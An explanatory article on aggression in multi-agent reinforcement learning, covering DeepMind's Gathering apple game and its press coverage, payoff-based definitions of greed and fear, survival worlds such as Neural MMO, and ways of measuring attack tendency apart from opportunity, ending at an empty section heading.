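# Aggression in multi-agent reinforcement learning: available actions and learned tendencies

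## What agents can do, can manage and tend to do

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared world. Each agent receives numerical rewards for some of what happens to it and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. One agent's actions change the rewards available to the others, and in many of these worlds an agent can also hit, remove or rob another. Some agents learn to do this often, while others learn not to. Aggression here means worsening another agent's prospects in one of these ways, and does not imply anger or malice.

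In February 2017, the press picked up an experiment by DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. Researchers had trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a computer game, in which each agent could also fire a beam that put the other out of play for a while. ScienceAlert reported that the system turned to "highly aggressive" strategies when it "feels like it's about to lose". Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive” when competition got stressful* brought up human-like emotional responses, and HuffPost's *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants* promised an insight into the "psychology" of selfish machines. Some coverage was calmer. In Fortune, Morris (2017), *Google is Studying How Robots Will Collaborate*, presented the experiment as a study of how learning machines work together and occasionally fail to.

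*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) calls some of its agents' policies "highly aggressive". Agents learned these policies where apples were scarce or where a hit kept the rival away for a long time, and less aggressive ones where apples were plentiful or absences short. So the phrase compares one setting with another. An agent earns one point for each apple it picks up, whatever the rival's total, and sees only a coloured patch of grid with no score on it. Nothing in its reward defines losing, so the claim in alarming reports that agents become aggressive when about to lose has no basis in the game. IFLScience later traced those reports back to the paper and pointed out that the study was mainly about how cooperation arises. Joel Leibo, the lead author, had made much the same point at the time in TechCentral's *When our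 robot overlords arrive, will they decide to kill us*, a reprinted Bloomberg report. He explained that whether agents learn to cooperate or compete depends strongly on their environment.

Agents had a beam in every version of the apple game but used it heavily in some versions and sparingly in others, so having the beam cannot explain the difference. Loukides (2017), in *Artificial intelligence*, a column for the publisher O'Reilly, argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiment, because a program that is allowed to fire lasers at its opponents will do so, and anyone who dislikes this should not give it a gun. He is right that an agent without a beam cannot tag anybody. But he also writes that a computer would shoot only as part of an efficient strategy for winning, which partly concedes that having a beam does not by itself determine how much an agent uses it.

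Whether an agent has a weapon, whether it can use it well, and whether it learns to use it are separate questions. The weapon is an affordance, an action made available by the rules of the game, and one can identify it from the rules without running any agents. Using the weapon well is a capability. The beam travels in a straight line and the rival moves, so an agent has to learn to aim. An agent's learned tendency is what it does with the weapon after training, when using it is optional.

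An agent's available actions, skills and tendencies can differ. At the very start of training, an agent acts at random, so it fires constantly but without skill. A good shot may not fire because there are enough apples for two. When an agent never fires, the number of shots doesn't show whether it had nothing to gain or couldn't aim. Leibo and colleagues say that picking apples hardly depends on the other agent, whereas hitting the other agent is difficult and a small network has trouble learning to do it. This explanation is more useful than ScienceAlert's account, which said the "less intelligent" versions "opted" for equal shares.

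The word affordance comes from the psychology of perception. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a 1979 book chapter, Gibson coined it for what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. What it offers depends on the animal, so a ledge at an adult's knee height is not a seat for a small child. Other animals also afford actions such as fighting and cooperating. For reinforcement learning, Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, defined affordances as the pairs of situation and action in which the action achieves its intended result, within a chosen tolerance. In their example, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that should be going to bed, so an afforded action need not be desirable. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to language models. Gibson's notion includes the animal's own build, but for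 studying aggression it is cleaner to leave out skill and count as an affordance whatever the rules let an agent do.

### How an agent learns to act

At every time step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and may receive a reward. In the apple game the observation is a window of coloured squares that extends 15 squares ahead of the agent and 10 to either side. The agent can take eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam, or stand still. The agent's policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. Leibo and colleagues used a neural network as the policy, with two hidden layers of 32 units each, which is tiny by later standards.

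Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the sum of all later rewards, with each one shrunk according to how far off it is:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, the default in the apple game, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. With γ at 0.9, it would count for less than a ten-thousandth. Discounting matters a good deal for attacks because an agent that shoots uses up a step in which it could have picked an apple, and any reward from the shot comes later.

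The agent does not know these sums in advance and has to estimate them. In Q-learning, the method behind the apple game, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a: the discounted sum that it can expect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and s′ is the situation it is now in. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available there. The expression in the large brackets is the gap between what the step turned out to be worth and the agent's earlier estimate. The learning rate, α (alpha), sets how much of that gap each update closes.

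An attack that earns no reward can still gain in value, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent fires, the rival disappears, and the old estimate for firing was 4. The reward r is 0, but with nobody else picking apples, the best estimate in the new situation is 6. The gap is 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, and with α at 0.1 the estimate for firing rises to about 4.19. If apples are so plentiful that the rival's absence makes no difference, the best estimate afterwards is still 4, so the gap is −0.04 and the estimate falls slightly. The rule, the beam and the zero reward for a hit are the same in both cases, so the different results come from the supply of apples.

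A table of all possible pictures would be too large, so the network produces the estimates, and training adjusts it to shrink the gaps over a stored and constantly refreshed batch of past steps. The agent also has to try things out, since it can't learn the value of an action it never takes. It usually does this by picking a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise the action with the highest estimate. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. One action in eight is the beam, so chance alone makes an agent fire on 12.5 per cent of its steps at the start and on a little over 1 per cent at the end of that schedule, and that much firing doesn't indicate a learned tendency.

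With more than one agent, the setting becomes a Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after all players have acted, and a separate reward function for each player. In the apple game, each player sees only its own part of the state. The reward a player can earn depends on the other players' policies, which are also changing.

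The simplest way to handle this is to ignore it. An independent learner applies the update above to its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. If a rival gets better at shooting, the learner experiences this as an environment that is slowly becoming more dangerous. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality, in which the agents do not reason about one another's learning. The agents also had no short-term memory, as Leibo noted in the TechCentral report, so they could not infer what the other agent intended.

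Aggression can only be a description of behaviour here, because the agent just takes in a picture and puts out eight numbers. Leibo and colleagues note that agents this simple have no internal variables that directly correspond to the factors social psychologists use to explain cooperation, such as trust or emotion, and they restrict their model to the part of cooperative behaviour that arises from habit. They define an aggressive policy as one that makes frequent attempts to tag the rival and so remove it from the game, which an observer can check by watching. Loukides was right that such a program doesn't shoot because it is scared or because shooting is fun. He is less convincing when he also rules out reflex, since a network without memory that turns the current picture straight into a button press is rather close to one.

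### Greed and fear as inequalities

Two agents can each learn what pays best for itself and both end up poorer than they needed to be. Game theorists call this a social dilemma and describe it, for two players who each either cooperate or defect, with four payoffs. R is the reward that each receives when both cooperate, and P the punishment that each receives when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a social dilemma if these conditions hold:

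- R > P: cooperating together beats defecting together.
- R > S: cooperating together beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: cooperating together beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition contains the motives. If T is above R, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and the name for this is greed. If P is above S, a player who expects the other to defect does better to defect as well, and the name for this is fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Leibo and colleagues give it these numbers, with the row player's payoff first:

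| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so two players who each follow their own interest both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. Other dilemmas have only one of the two motives. Chicken has only greed, because mutual defection is the worst result for both players, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. A Stag Hunt player who is confident that the other will cooperate therefore has no reason to defect, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the same confidence only raises the payoff the player expects from defecting.

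Greed and fear here are names for differences between payoffs. In the apple game, greed is the gain from removing a rival and having all the apples, and fear is the loss from not using the beam while the rival does. ScienceAlert and HuffPost both printed a sentence about the "greed motivation" without the inequality that defines it, so a reader would almost certainly take it for a feeling.

The table is hard to apply to a Markov game because no single action counts as "defect". A player steps, turns and fires hundreds of times, and cooperation or defection is a property of the whole policy. Leibo and colleagues therefore choose a measure of behaviour, such as how aggressive a policy is, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, those above the upper one as defecting, and those in between as neither. The researchers then let the policies play one another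 and enter the average total rewards as R, P, S and T. If these numbers satisfy the conditions, they call the game a sequential social dilemma. With this method, researchers must still decide what counts as defection, but they can also consider that one policy may be much harder to learn than the other, which the four-number table leaves out.

### When attack is part of the task

How much we can infer from a learned attack depends on what the designer rewarded. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to capture each other's flags, and tagging an opponent sends that opponent back to base. By default, the game awards 1 point for tagging an opponent, 2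 if the opponent is carrying a flag, and 6 for capturing a flag. The best agents learned their own weights for thirteen kinds of event instead of using those points unchanged, but the starting weights already rewarded tagging, and the weight on tagging doubled during training.

These agents tag often and accurately. Jaderberg and colleagues measured a tagging accuracy of 80 per cent, against 48 per cent for human players. When they discarded some of the agents' hits to lower their accuracy to the human level, without retraining them, the agents still won more often than the humans did. These results are good evidence of capability but poor evidence of tendency, because an agent that did not tag would be failing at its task. Removing the points for tagging would not change this much, since one team's win is the other's loss and anything that sets the opponents back helps. The scripted bots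 that served as opponents have an "aggression" setting, fixed at 0.1 for the weakest bots and 1.0 for the strongest, so their tendency was programmed rather than learned.

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) write in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's own account, that a tag in the apple game "does not trigger a reward". Both agents can do well at once. Tagging can still increase an agent's reward indirectly when apples are scarce, so the agents are following the reward here just as they do in Capture the Flag. But in the apple game this benefit depends on circumstances outside the attack itself. An experimenter can change those circumstances without changing the beam and see whether the agents keep firing.

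## When attacking a rival pays: the Gathering experiments

Leibo and colleagues call the apple game Gathering. Two agents share a map for an episode of 1,000 steps. Picked apples grow back after a fixed number of steps. An agent tags its rival by hitting it twice with the beam, which removes the rival from the game for a fixed number of steps. Tagging earns no points, so the only possible reason to fire is that a missing rival leaves more apples.

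Leibo and colleagues varied how long an apple takes to grow back and how long a tagged agent stays out of the game. They trained agents under different combinations of the two for 40 million steps (40,000 episodes), then measured the beam-use rate, which is the number of beam actions divided by the time both agents are in play. The rate counts misses as well as hits.

Agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when tagged players were removed for longer. Leibo and colleagues plot the firing rates across the full range of settings and infer a trend, not a threshold at which agents turn aggressive. The apple respawn time gives cleaner evidence because it does not affect the beam, whereas a longer removal makes each tag more powerful.

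They call the removal time "conflict cost", which is easy to misread as a penalty for attacking. The agents fought more when the removal time was longer. The victim loses that many steps of picking apples, and the attacker's only benefit is its rival's absence during those steps. An attack takes time because the attacker must turn, aim and hit twice, but a longer removal does not add to that time. It is a disadvantage to the attacker only because its rival may tag it too.

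### What one attack is worth

A short calculation shows why both settings matter. The numbers are invented, and the calculation does not come from Leibo and colleagues. Let s be the number of apples the map supplies per step, and h the most one agent can harvest per step. Let c be the number of steps an agent spends aiming instead of picking, and T the number of steps the rival is then away.

While both agents pick apples, each gets half the supply, or as much as it can manage if that is less: min(h, s/2). An agent on its own gets min(h, s). The gain from one attack is the extra harvest while the rival is away, minus the harvest lost while aiming:

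T × [ min(h, s) − min(h, s/2) ] − c × min(h, s/2)

With h at 0.5 and c at 10, three settings give these results:

| Supply s | Removal T | Harvest per step when sharing | Harvest per step when alone | Gain from one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.2 | +1.5 apples |
| 1 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 apples |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 apples |

The agent has the same beam in all three cases and needs the same time to aim it. In the first, removing the rival doubles the agent's harvest for 25 steps, which more than makes up for the ten steps of aiming. In the second, the agent is already picking as fast as it can, so removing the rival gains it nothing and it loses the time spent aiming. Leibo and colleagues found that agents were peaceful where apples were most abundant, and they give the same reason, that the apples came back faster than one agent could collect them. In the third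 case, the rival returns before the attacker has made up for the time it spent aiming.

The respawn time controls s directly. If an apple takes 50 steps to grow back, ten spots can supply at most 0.2 apples per step. If the respawn time is shortened to ten steps, they can supply up to one apple per step, and an attack that previously gained 1.5 apples now loses five.

As long as the supply is no more than one agent can harvest, the formula simplifies to (s/2) × (T − c). An attack is then worthwhile if the rival stays away for longer than the aiming took, and the supply affects only the size of the gain. Above that level, the gain shrinks as the supply grows, and it can reach zero while there are still too few apples to keep both agents fully busy. With T at 25 and c at 10, this happens at a supply of about 0.71, although two agents could harvest 1.

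At the other extreme, an attack on a nearly bare map gains very little. It is worth 0.15 of an apple at a supply of 0.02, compared with 3.75 apples at a supply of 0.5. In DeepMind's account, Leibo and colleagues report that greater scarcity led to more tagging, and they mention no decline when apples were extremely rare. Agents might be expected to fire less there too, because such a small advantage is hard to detect in noisy experience. Apples may not have been scarce enough in the experiments to produce a decline, or the agents may have responded to the proportional gain, which does not shrink with the supply.

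The calculation treats an apple 30 steps from now as worth the same as one now, although the agents discount later rewards. It also assumes that the two agents share the apples evenly and that the rival never shoots back. The last assumption matters most, because both agents in Gathering can shoot and both are learning.

### Measuring the dilemma

To find out what happens when peaceful and aggressive agents meet, Leibo and colleagues filled the four cells of the dilemma table with scores from actual play, and called the result an empirical payoff matrix. The procedure runs as follows:

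1. Collect policies from the training runs. Those that learned with plentiful apples and short removals serve as cooperators, and those that learned with scarce apples and long removals serve as defectors.
2. Choose one respawn time and one removal time for the test game.
3. Draw a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players, and let them meet in every combination: two cooperators, two defectors, and one of each in both seatings.
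4. Enter the apples that each player collected in an episode into the matching cell.
5. Repeat with fresh draws until the averages settle, then check whether they satisfy the conditions for a social dilemma.
6. Do the same for the other combinations of respawn and removal time.

Some combinations were not dilemmas, either because mutual peace was no better than mutual attack or because neither greed nor fear was present. Most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear.

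The fear is less obvious than the greed, because it requires mutual attackers to do better than the victim of a one-sided attack, even though two agents that keep shooting at each other waste a lot of time. Leibo and colleagues explain that mutual attackers typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an attacker never gets that time, because it never removes its rival.

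The invented numbers from the first case above can be extended to a whole episode to show this. Suppose again that the supply is 0.2 apples per step, aiming takes ten steps and a tagged agent is away for 25. Suppose also that a peaceful agent keeps to its own half of the apples while its rival is aiming. The scores over 1,000 steps, with the row player's first, are then roughly:

| | Other picks apples | Other attacks |
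|---|---|---|
| **Picks apples** | 100, 100 | 29, 143 |
| **Attacks** | 143, 29 | 71, 71 |

Two peaceful agents each collect 0.1 apples per step, or 100 per episode. An attacker with a peaceful rival repeats a 35-step cycle in which it collects nothing for ten steps, then five apples during 25 steps alone, for a total of 143 per episode. Its victim collects apples only during the ten steps of each cycle before it is tagged, and ends up with 29. When both attack, neither collects anything for ten steps, and then one of them, with equal probability, is alone for 25. Each averages 2.5 apples per cycle, or 71 per episode. Greed and fear are both about 43 apples here, and the game meets all the conditions of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

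If the supply in this example rises to 1, two peaceful agents collect 500 apples each, while an agent that attacks a peaceful rival gets only 357, so greed no longer gives it a reason to attack. But an agent facing an attacker still does slightly better by shooting back, collecting 179 apples instead of 143. This advantage disappears if aiming takes 15 steps instead of ten. Still, the claim that agents have no motive to attack when apples are plentiful may hold only when their rivals are busy gathering.

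The payoff matrix also separates the actions available to agents from the tendencies they have learned. When Leibo and colleagues compared beam use across settings, each pair of agents had learned in a different game. Within one payoff matrix, all the agents play the same game, with the same beam, removal time and supply of apples. If a defector collects more than a cooperator there, the difference must come from the policies they had already learned, because the rules allow both agents the same actions.

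However, the matrix does not separate an agent's tendency to shoot from its skill at shooting. Agents from harsh settings had more practice, so they probably aim better as well as fire more often. The researchers also sorted policies by where they had trained, a rougher method than the formal definition of a sequential social dilemma, which classifies each policy by its measured aggressiveness. A policy from a mild setting that happened to shoot a lot would still have counted as a cooperator. This shortcut seems reasonable because beam use followed the training settings so clearly.

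Agents can also learn different tendencies on the same map with the same rules. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of multi-agent test games, includes Territory, in which nine players claim resources by painting them in their own colour and can zap one another. Its designers wanted an aggressive opponent that still pursued the game's real rewards, so they trained a bot on those rewards alone, alongside partners that received extra reward for zapping. Playing with these partners led the bot to attack often and try to take other players' resources. In one test, the bot joins eight players, who can defend themselves or move to unclaimed resources elsewhere.

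### Later versions of Gathering

Later work has mostly used Gathering as a fixed test for comparing ways of producing good policies, rather than to check the scarcity result. An obvious check would be to vary the respawn time again with other learning methods and see whether beam use changes with it.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), in which language models write the agents' policies as programs, keeps the basic rules. Two hits remove a rival for 25 steps, and apples grow back after 25 steps. Both numbers are fixed, so this version can't be used to compare scarcity with plenty. Its 120 or so apple spots can supply up to 4.8 apples per step, but an agent moves at most one square per step and so can hardly collect more than one apple. Four or fewer agents would therefore have more apples than they could pick and, by the calculation above, no reason to attack. Peaceful behaviour in such a game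 could simply result from the plentiful supply of apples.

*Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) had earlier reused Gathering to test a method for making agents cooperate. It fixed the apple respawn time at 40 frames and the removal time at 20. Because it used only this setting, its results cannot show what happens when apples become scarcer.

The name Gathering does not always refer to the same game. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) uses it for a game in which apples grow back faster when more apples hang nearby. This rule comes from the Commons Game of *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), in which agents can ruin their own supply by picking too much. Smith and colleagues used two maps, one with a single dense grove and one with many scattered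 groves, to compare algorithms for solving games. They measured how much a player could gain by switching to another policy and did not study how often agents fire.

Apples regrow differently in the two games, so the same amount of firing may have different causes. In the original game, apples regrow on a timer, and a tag mainly changes who gets them. In the Commons Game, removing a rival that overharvests can also protect the stock from which new apples grow, so an agent could gain from a tag even after the rival returns.

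Newer collections follow the Commons Game rather than the original Gathering game. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine fast-running social dilemmas, but not Gathering. The most similar game is a harvest game with two rooms full of apples, each with a single entrance that an agent can guard by zapping intruders. *SocialJax* measures cooperation in this game by counting the apples left on the map. The count is a sensible measure of sustainable harvesting, but it can be high either because agents restrain themselves or because an agent keeps others out of a room.

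*OpenSocialJax* (2026) also has a harvest game with a beam, and there too a zap neither adds nor removes points. The beam is much shorter than in Gathering and has a brief cooldown after each shot. Apples ripen and eventually rot, and an eaten apple grows back only while other apples remain nearby. Scarcity therefore depends partly on how the agents have been eating, so if attacks became more common as apples ran out, it would take some care to work out which caused which.

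### Survival worlds with optional combat

In larger worlds, agents have to find food and water to stay alive, and they can also attack each other. An agent can survive by foraging without fighting, although it may have to cope with others that attack it.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest example, with simulated populations of more than 60,000 agents. Each agent is a small neural network that stays the same for life, with no rewards or reinforcement learning. An agent that has gathered enough resources can produce a child with a slightly altered copy of its network, so behaviour that helps agents survive and reproduce spreads over generations. A single attack kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. The victims' resources fall to the ground, where the attacker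 can eat them.

Bejjani and colleagues tested the effect of weakening attacks. A full-strength attack does ten points of damage, enough to kill any agent at once. When they halved the damage, agents attacked considerably less often and a smaller share of their attacks killed. Halving it again made little further difference. Their explanation is that a weak attack is less useful, so selection favours it less and the agents do not become as good at it. This agrees with the removal-time result in Gathering, where agents also attacked more when a successful attack gained them more.

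The populations with weaker attacks also grew larger, while the total amount of biomass, the material agents need to reproduce, stayed the same. More agents were competing for the same biomass, yet there was less fighting. If crowding alone were enough to produce aggression, we would expect more fighting.

In another comparison, children started with one health point instead of five and healed more slowly, and agents attacked somewhat less often. Bejjani and colleagues suspect that weak newborns have to concentrate on foraging. In the earlier calculation, this would mean that they lose more by spending time on an attack. Eyesight also affected aggression. Agents without vision attacked at a rate of about 0.032 per agent, and about 31 per cent of their attacks killed. Agents that could see a nine-by-nine area around them attacked less than half as often, but about 73 per cent of their attacks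 killed, so the number of attacks alone would have been a poor measure of their skill.

None of this tests whether hungry populations evolve to fight more. Bejjani and colleagues varied the supply of resources by changing how much biomass the world contained at the start and how fast it produced energy, but they switched off the attack action in that world to study how agents learn to travel inland for food. They also have a world with attacks, so they would only need to combine the two to test the effect of scarcity on fighting.

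In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a survival world of the same name, modelled on massively multiplayer online role-playing games. Agents got one point for every step they stayed alive and nothing for fighting. Each agent starts with 32 units of food and 32 of water, and uses one of each per step. A forest tile provides five units of food and is then bare, but has a 2.5 per cent chance of growing back at each step.

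An agent can choose among three kinds of attack:

- A melee attack does ten points of damage to a neighbour, which kills an agent in full health.
- A ranged attack does two points at up to two squares.
- A mage attack does one point at up to three squares and freezes the target for two steps.

In Neural MMO, every point of damage also transfers one unit of food and one of water from the victim to the attacker. A successful melee attack on a healthy agent therefore yields ten units of each, as much food as two forest tiles provide. In Gathering, an attacker benefits only from its rival's absence, so tagging a rival can be worthless when resources are plentiful. Attacking in Neural MMO can be worthwhile even with a full forest tile nearby, so there is less reason to expect abundance alone to prevent it.

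Suarez and colleagues found that populations trained with combat easily beat populations trained only to forage when the two met in a world with combat. They describe this as a sanity check. It shows that combat experience is useful where others can attack, but not how often the agents chose to attack when they could have foraged. The design also reduced the skill that combat required, because in the main experiments attacks automatically targeted the agent with the lowest health, and the researchers had deliberately made melee attacks too strong.

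Suarez and colleagues also trained populations of different sizes, with at most 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents alive at once, while food grew back at the same rate. Larger populations had less food per agent, so this comes close to a test of scarcity. But the paper reports how well agents survived in tournaments and how much of the map they explored, not how often they attacked at each population size. Larger populations explored more of the map because agents spread out to avoid one another. An agent on a large map can respond to competition by leaving, which the loser of a contest for apples in Gathering has little chance to do. The researchers add that clear patterns of avoidance depend on meetings with other agents being unfavourable, and that they ensured this was so when they measured exploration. The result is therefore evidence about agents that have good reason to keep their distance,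 and weaker evidence about the effects of competition in general.

Later work kept combat as one option among several. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (2021) describes how strong fighters can shut others out of rich regions, while agents that move well survive by foraging and evasion. The platform lets researchers adjust the accuracy, damage and reach of attacks, and so vary the value of attacking. The version in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has 128 agents that forage, fight, improve their skills and trade on a market. An agent that is short of something can buy it instead of robbing others or retreating. However, the competition compared learning methods and did not experiment with the food supply.

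*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a version of Neural MMO in which agents can also reproduce and each agent benefits from the survival of its relatives. As the population nears the limit the land can support, resources become scarce and agents must choose between helping close and distant relatives. The paper suggests that scarcity might encourage cooperation, but perhaps only between types that share more than half their genes. This is only a proposal, but it raises the possibility that scarcity leads agents to attack some agents and help others, which an average attack rate would hide.

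The closest thing to a second test of scarcity is an older experiment in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018). Khan, Zhang and colleagues placed 160 pieces of food in the centre of a map and varied the number of agents competing for them over 200 steps. With 230 agents, or about 0.7 pieces of food each, the agents learned to gather food without killing each other, and on average 227 were alive at the end. With 630 agents, or about a quarter of a piece each, 490 survived. Losses rose from about 1 per cent of the agents to 22 per cent. The agents ate all the food in both cases.

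Khan and colleagues also report that agents further from the food did the killing, while those close to it rushed in to eat. One would expect this if agents weigh an attack against the harvest they give up for it. An agent at the back of the crowd has little chance of eating soon, so it gives up almost nothing by fighting, whereas an agent next to the food gives up a lot.

The result agrees with Gathering, but it is weaker evidence that scarcity caused the attacks, because this game also rewards attacking directly. An agent loses 0.1 points for attacking alone and earns 1 point for attacking as part of a group. Groups form more easily in a crowd, so the larger population may have fought more because the group reward was easier to earn. A crowd also puts more targets within reach. All agents shared one policy trained to increase their total reward, so they were not self-interested learners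 like the pair in Gathering. One could separate these explanations by removing the rewards for attacking and keeping the population at 230 while reducing the food to about 58 pieces, which would leave each agent with the same share as in the crowd of 630.

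## How to measure aggression apart from opportunity

Khan and colleagues counted the agents that died, while Leibo and colleagues counted shots. Both numbers depend on an agent's tendency to attack, but also on how often it comes within range of a rival, how well it aims and how well the rival dodges. To isolate the tendency, an experimenter has to know when an agent could have attacked and what it did then.

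### Counting shots and counting absences

Leibo and colleagues measured the beam-use rate in Gathering as F / T_both, where F is the number of beam actions and T_both is the number of steps when both agents are in play. An agent that fires 40 times in 800 such steps has a rate of 5 per cent. Steps when one agent is out of the game are excluded because the other has nobody to shoot at.

Leibo and colleagues mention no such restriction on F, however. If F includes shots at an empty map, a longer removal raises the rate even when the agent's behaviour toward a present rival does not change. In the earlier invented example of an attacker with a peaceful rival, the two share the map for only about 286 of 1,000 steps. Suppose exploration makes the attacker fire at random on 1.25 per cent of all its steps. Those 12 or 13 stray shots add about 4.4 percentage points to its rate, instead of the 1.25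 points that random firing would add if F excluded shots at an empty map. Agents could therefore look somewhat more aggressive than they were in settings with long removals.

Counting misses along with hits is useful because an agent that shoots at its rival and misses is still attacking. But an agent with poor aim needs more attempts for each tag, so it gets a higher rate than an agent with good aim that tags equally often. The rival's skill also affects the rate. Agents that learned from a larger store of past steps fired less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to extra experience improving an agent's ability to avoid the beam more than its aim.

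The peace metric, from *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, counts absent agents instead of shots:

P = (N × T − R) / T

N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, and R the number of steps that agents spend removed, summed over all agents. The researchers average the result over episodes. In their Commons Game, a tag removes its victim for 25 steps. With 12 agents and 1,000 steps, P is 12 if nobody tags anybody. Eighty tags remove agents for a total of 2,000 steps and lower P to 10. If each removal lasted 50 steps, 40 tags would lower P by the same amount, so P can be used to compare the number of attacks in two games only if their removal times are equal.

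Missed shots do not affect P, so a group that fires constantly and hits nobody gets the same score as a group that never fires. P also does not show who is attacking. It comes to 10 whether one agent made all 80 tags or all twelve took part. Breaking the number down by agent does not help, because an agent's absences show only how often others hit it. In one experiment with the Commons Game, only one of the twelve agents could tag. That agent would look like the most peaceful of the twelve because nobody could tag it, although it was the only one attacking.

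Crediting each hit to the agent that fired solves this problem, but the count still depends on the opponent. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) counted zaps over whole training runs. Successful zaps rose from 3,300 in one setting to 12,000 in another, and the paper interprets this as a sign that one type of agent had adopted zapping as a way of defecting. But the cooperative type also zapped more when it played against an agent trained with a different algorithm, so a higher count may come from a change of opponent.

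### Shots per opportunity

A firing rate calculated only over the steps on which a shot could hit is a closer measure of an agent's learned tendency toward aggression. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two agents each spend 1,000 steps in play with a rival.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Shots in 1,000 shared steps | 100 | 40 |
| **Raw rate** | **10%** | **4%** |
| Steps with the rival in the line of fire | 100 | 50 |
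| Shots on those steps | 10 | 40 |
| **Rate given an opportunity** | **10%** | **80%** |
| Rate on all other steps | 10% (90 of 900) | 0% (0 of 950) |

A's raw firing rate is two and a half times B's, but A is no more likely to fire at a rival than at empty space, so its shots show no sign of being attacks. B fires at a rival in four out of five opportunities and never fires otherwise. The difference in how often they fire when they have the opportunity is unlikely to be due to chance. If the steps were independent, which is not quite true in a game, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 6 to 17 per cent for A and 67 to 89 per cent for B.

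The raw rate is a weighted average of the two rates below it:

raw rate = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₀

Here w is the share of steps with the rival in the line of fire, p₁ is the firing rate on those steps, and p₀ is the rate on the others. B's raw rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.04, or 4 per cent. If the rival crossed B's path twice as often, this rate would double to 8 per cent even though B responded to a target as before. A crowded map can also raise raw rates this way. The difference p₁ − p₀ is how much a target changes an agent's firing rate, which is zero for A and 80 percentage points for B.

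These figures also need a baseline. A uniformly random agent fires 12.5 per cent of the time, slightly more often than A. If exploration stays on at 10 per cent during the test, random actions alone produce a firing rate of 1.25 per cent. An agent that chooses to fire at a rate g then shows a rate of 0.9 × g + 1.25 per cent, so an observed 4 per cent corresponds to a chosen rate of about 3.1 per cent. B's numbers are very unlikely to have come from such a test, because exploration would have made it fire about 12 times in the 950 steps without a target.

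Whether an agent has an opportunity to attack depends on its weapon. The appendix to the Commons Game study describes a beam 20 squares long and five wide, which covers up to 100 squares. The beam in *OpenSocialJax* covers four: the square in front of the agent, the one beyond it, and the two beside the first. It also cannot fire again for a short time after each shot. If an experimenter counted the steps in that pause as opportunities, an agent that fires at every real chance would look restrained. A rival outside the agent's view should not count as an opportunity either, since the agent cannot respond to it.

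Agents also create some of their own opportunities. An agent that chases its rival has the rival in its line of fire more often, and turning to face the rival is already part of the attack. An agent that keeps its distance may get very few opportunities to attack and take them all, perhaps in self-defence. It is therefore best to report w next to p₁ and, if possible, to record how each opportunity arose.

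Some shots at empty ground have a purpose too. The lone tagger in the Commons Game used its beam to keep others out of a territory, and an agent could do this partly by firing across an entrance before anyone reaches it. Those shots would count towards p₀. One remedy is to count a shot as an attack if a rival was about to enter the squares it covered, but the experimenter then has to decide how many steps ahead to look.

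Leibo and colleagues did not relate their beam-use rate to the rival's position. Their definition of a sequential social dilemma uses two thresholds to separate cooperators from defectors, and the choice of measure can change how an agent is classified. With thresholds of 5 and 8 per cent on the raw rate, A is a defector and B a cooperator, but thresholds of 20 and 50 per cent on p₁ reverse these labels. Nothing in the game determines these thresholds, so a conclusion is safer if it holds over a range of them and for both measures.

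### Comparison runs

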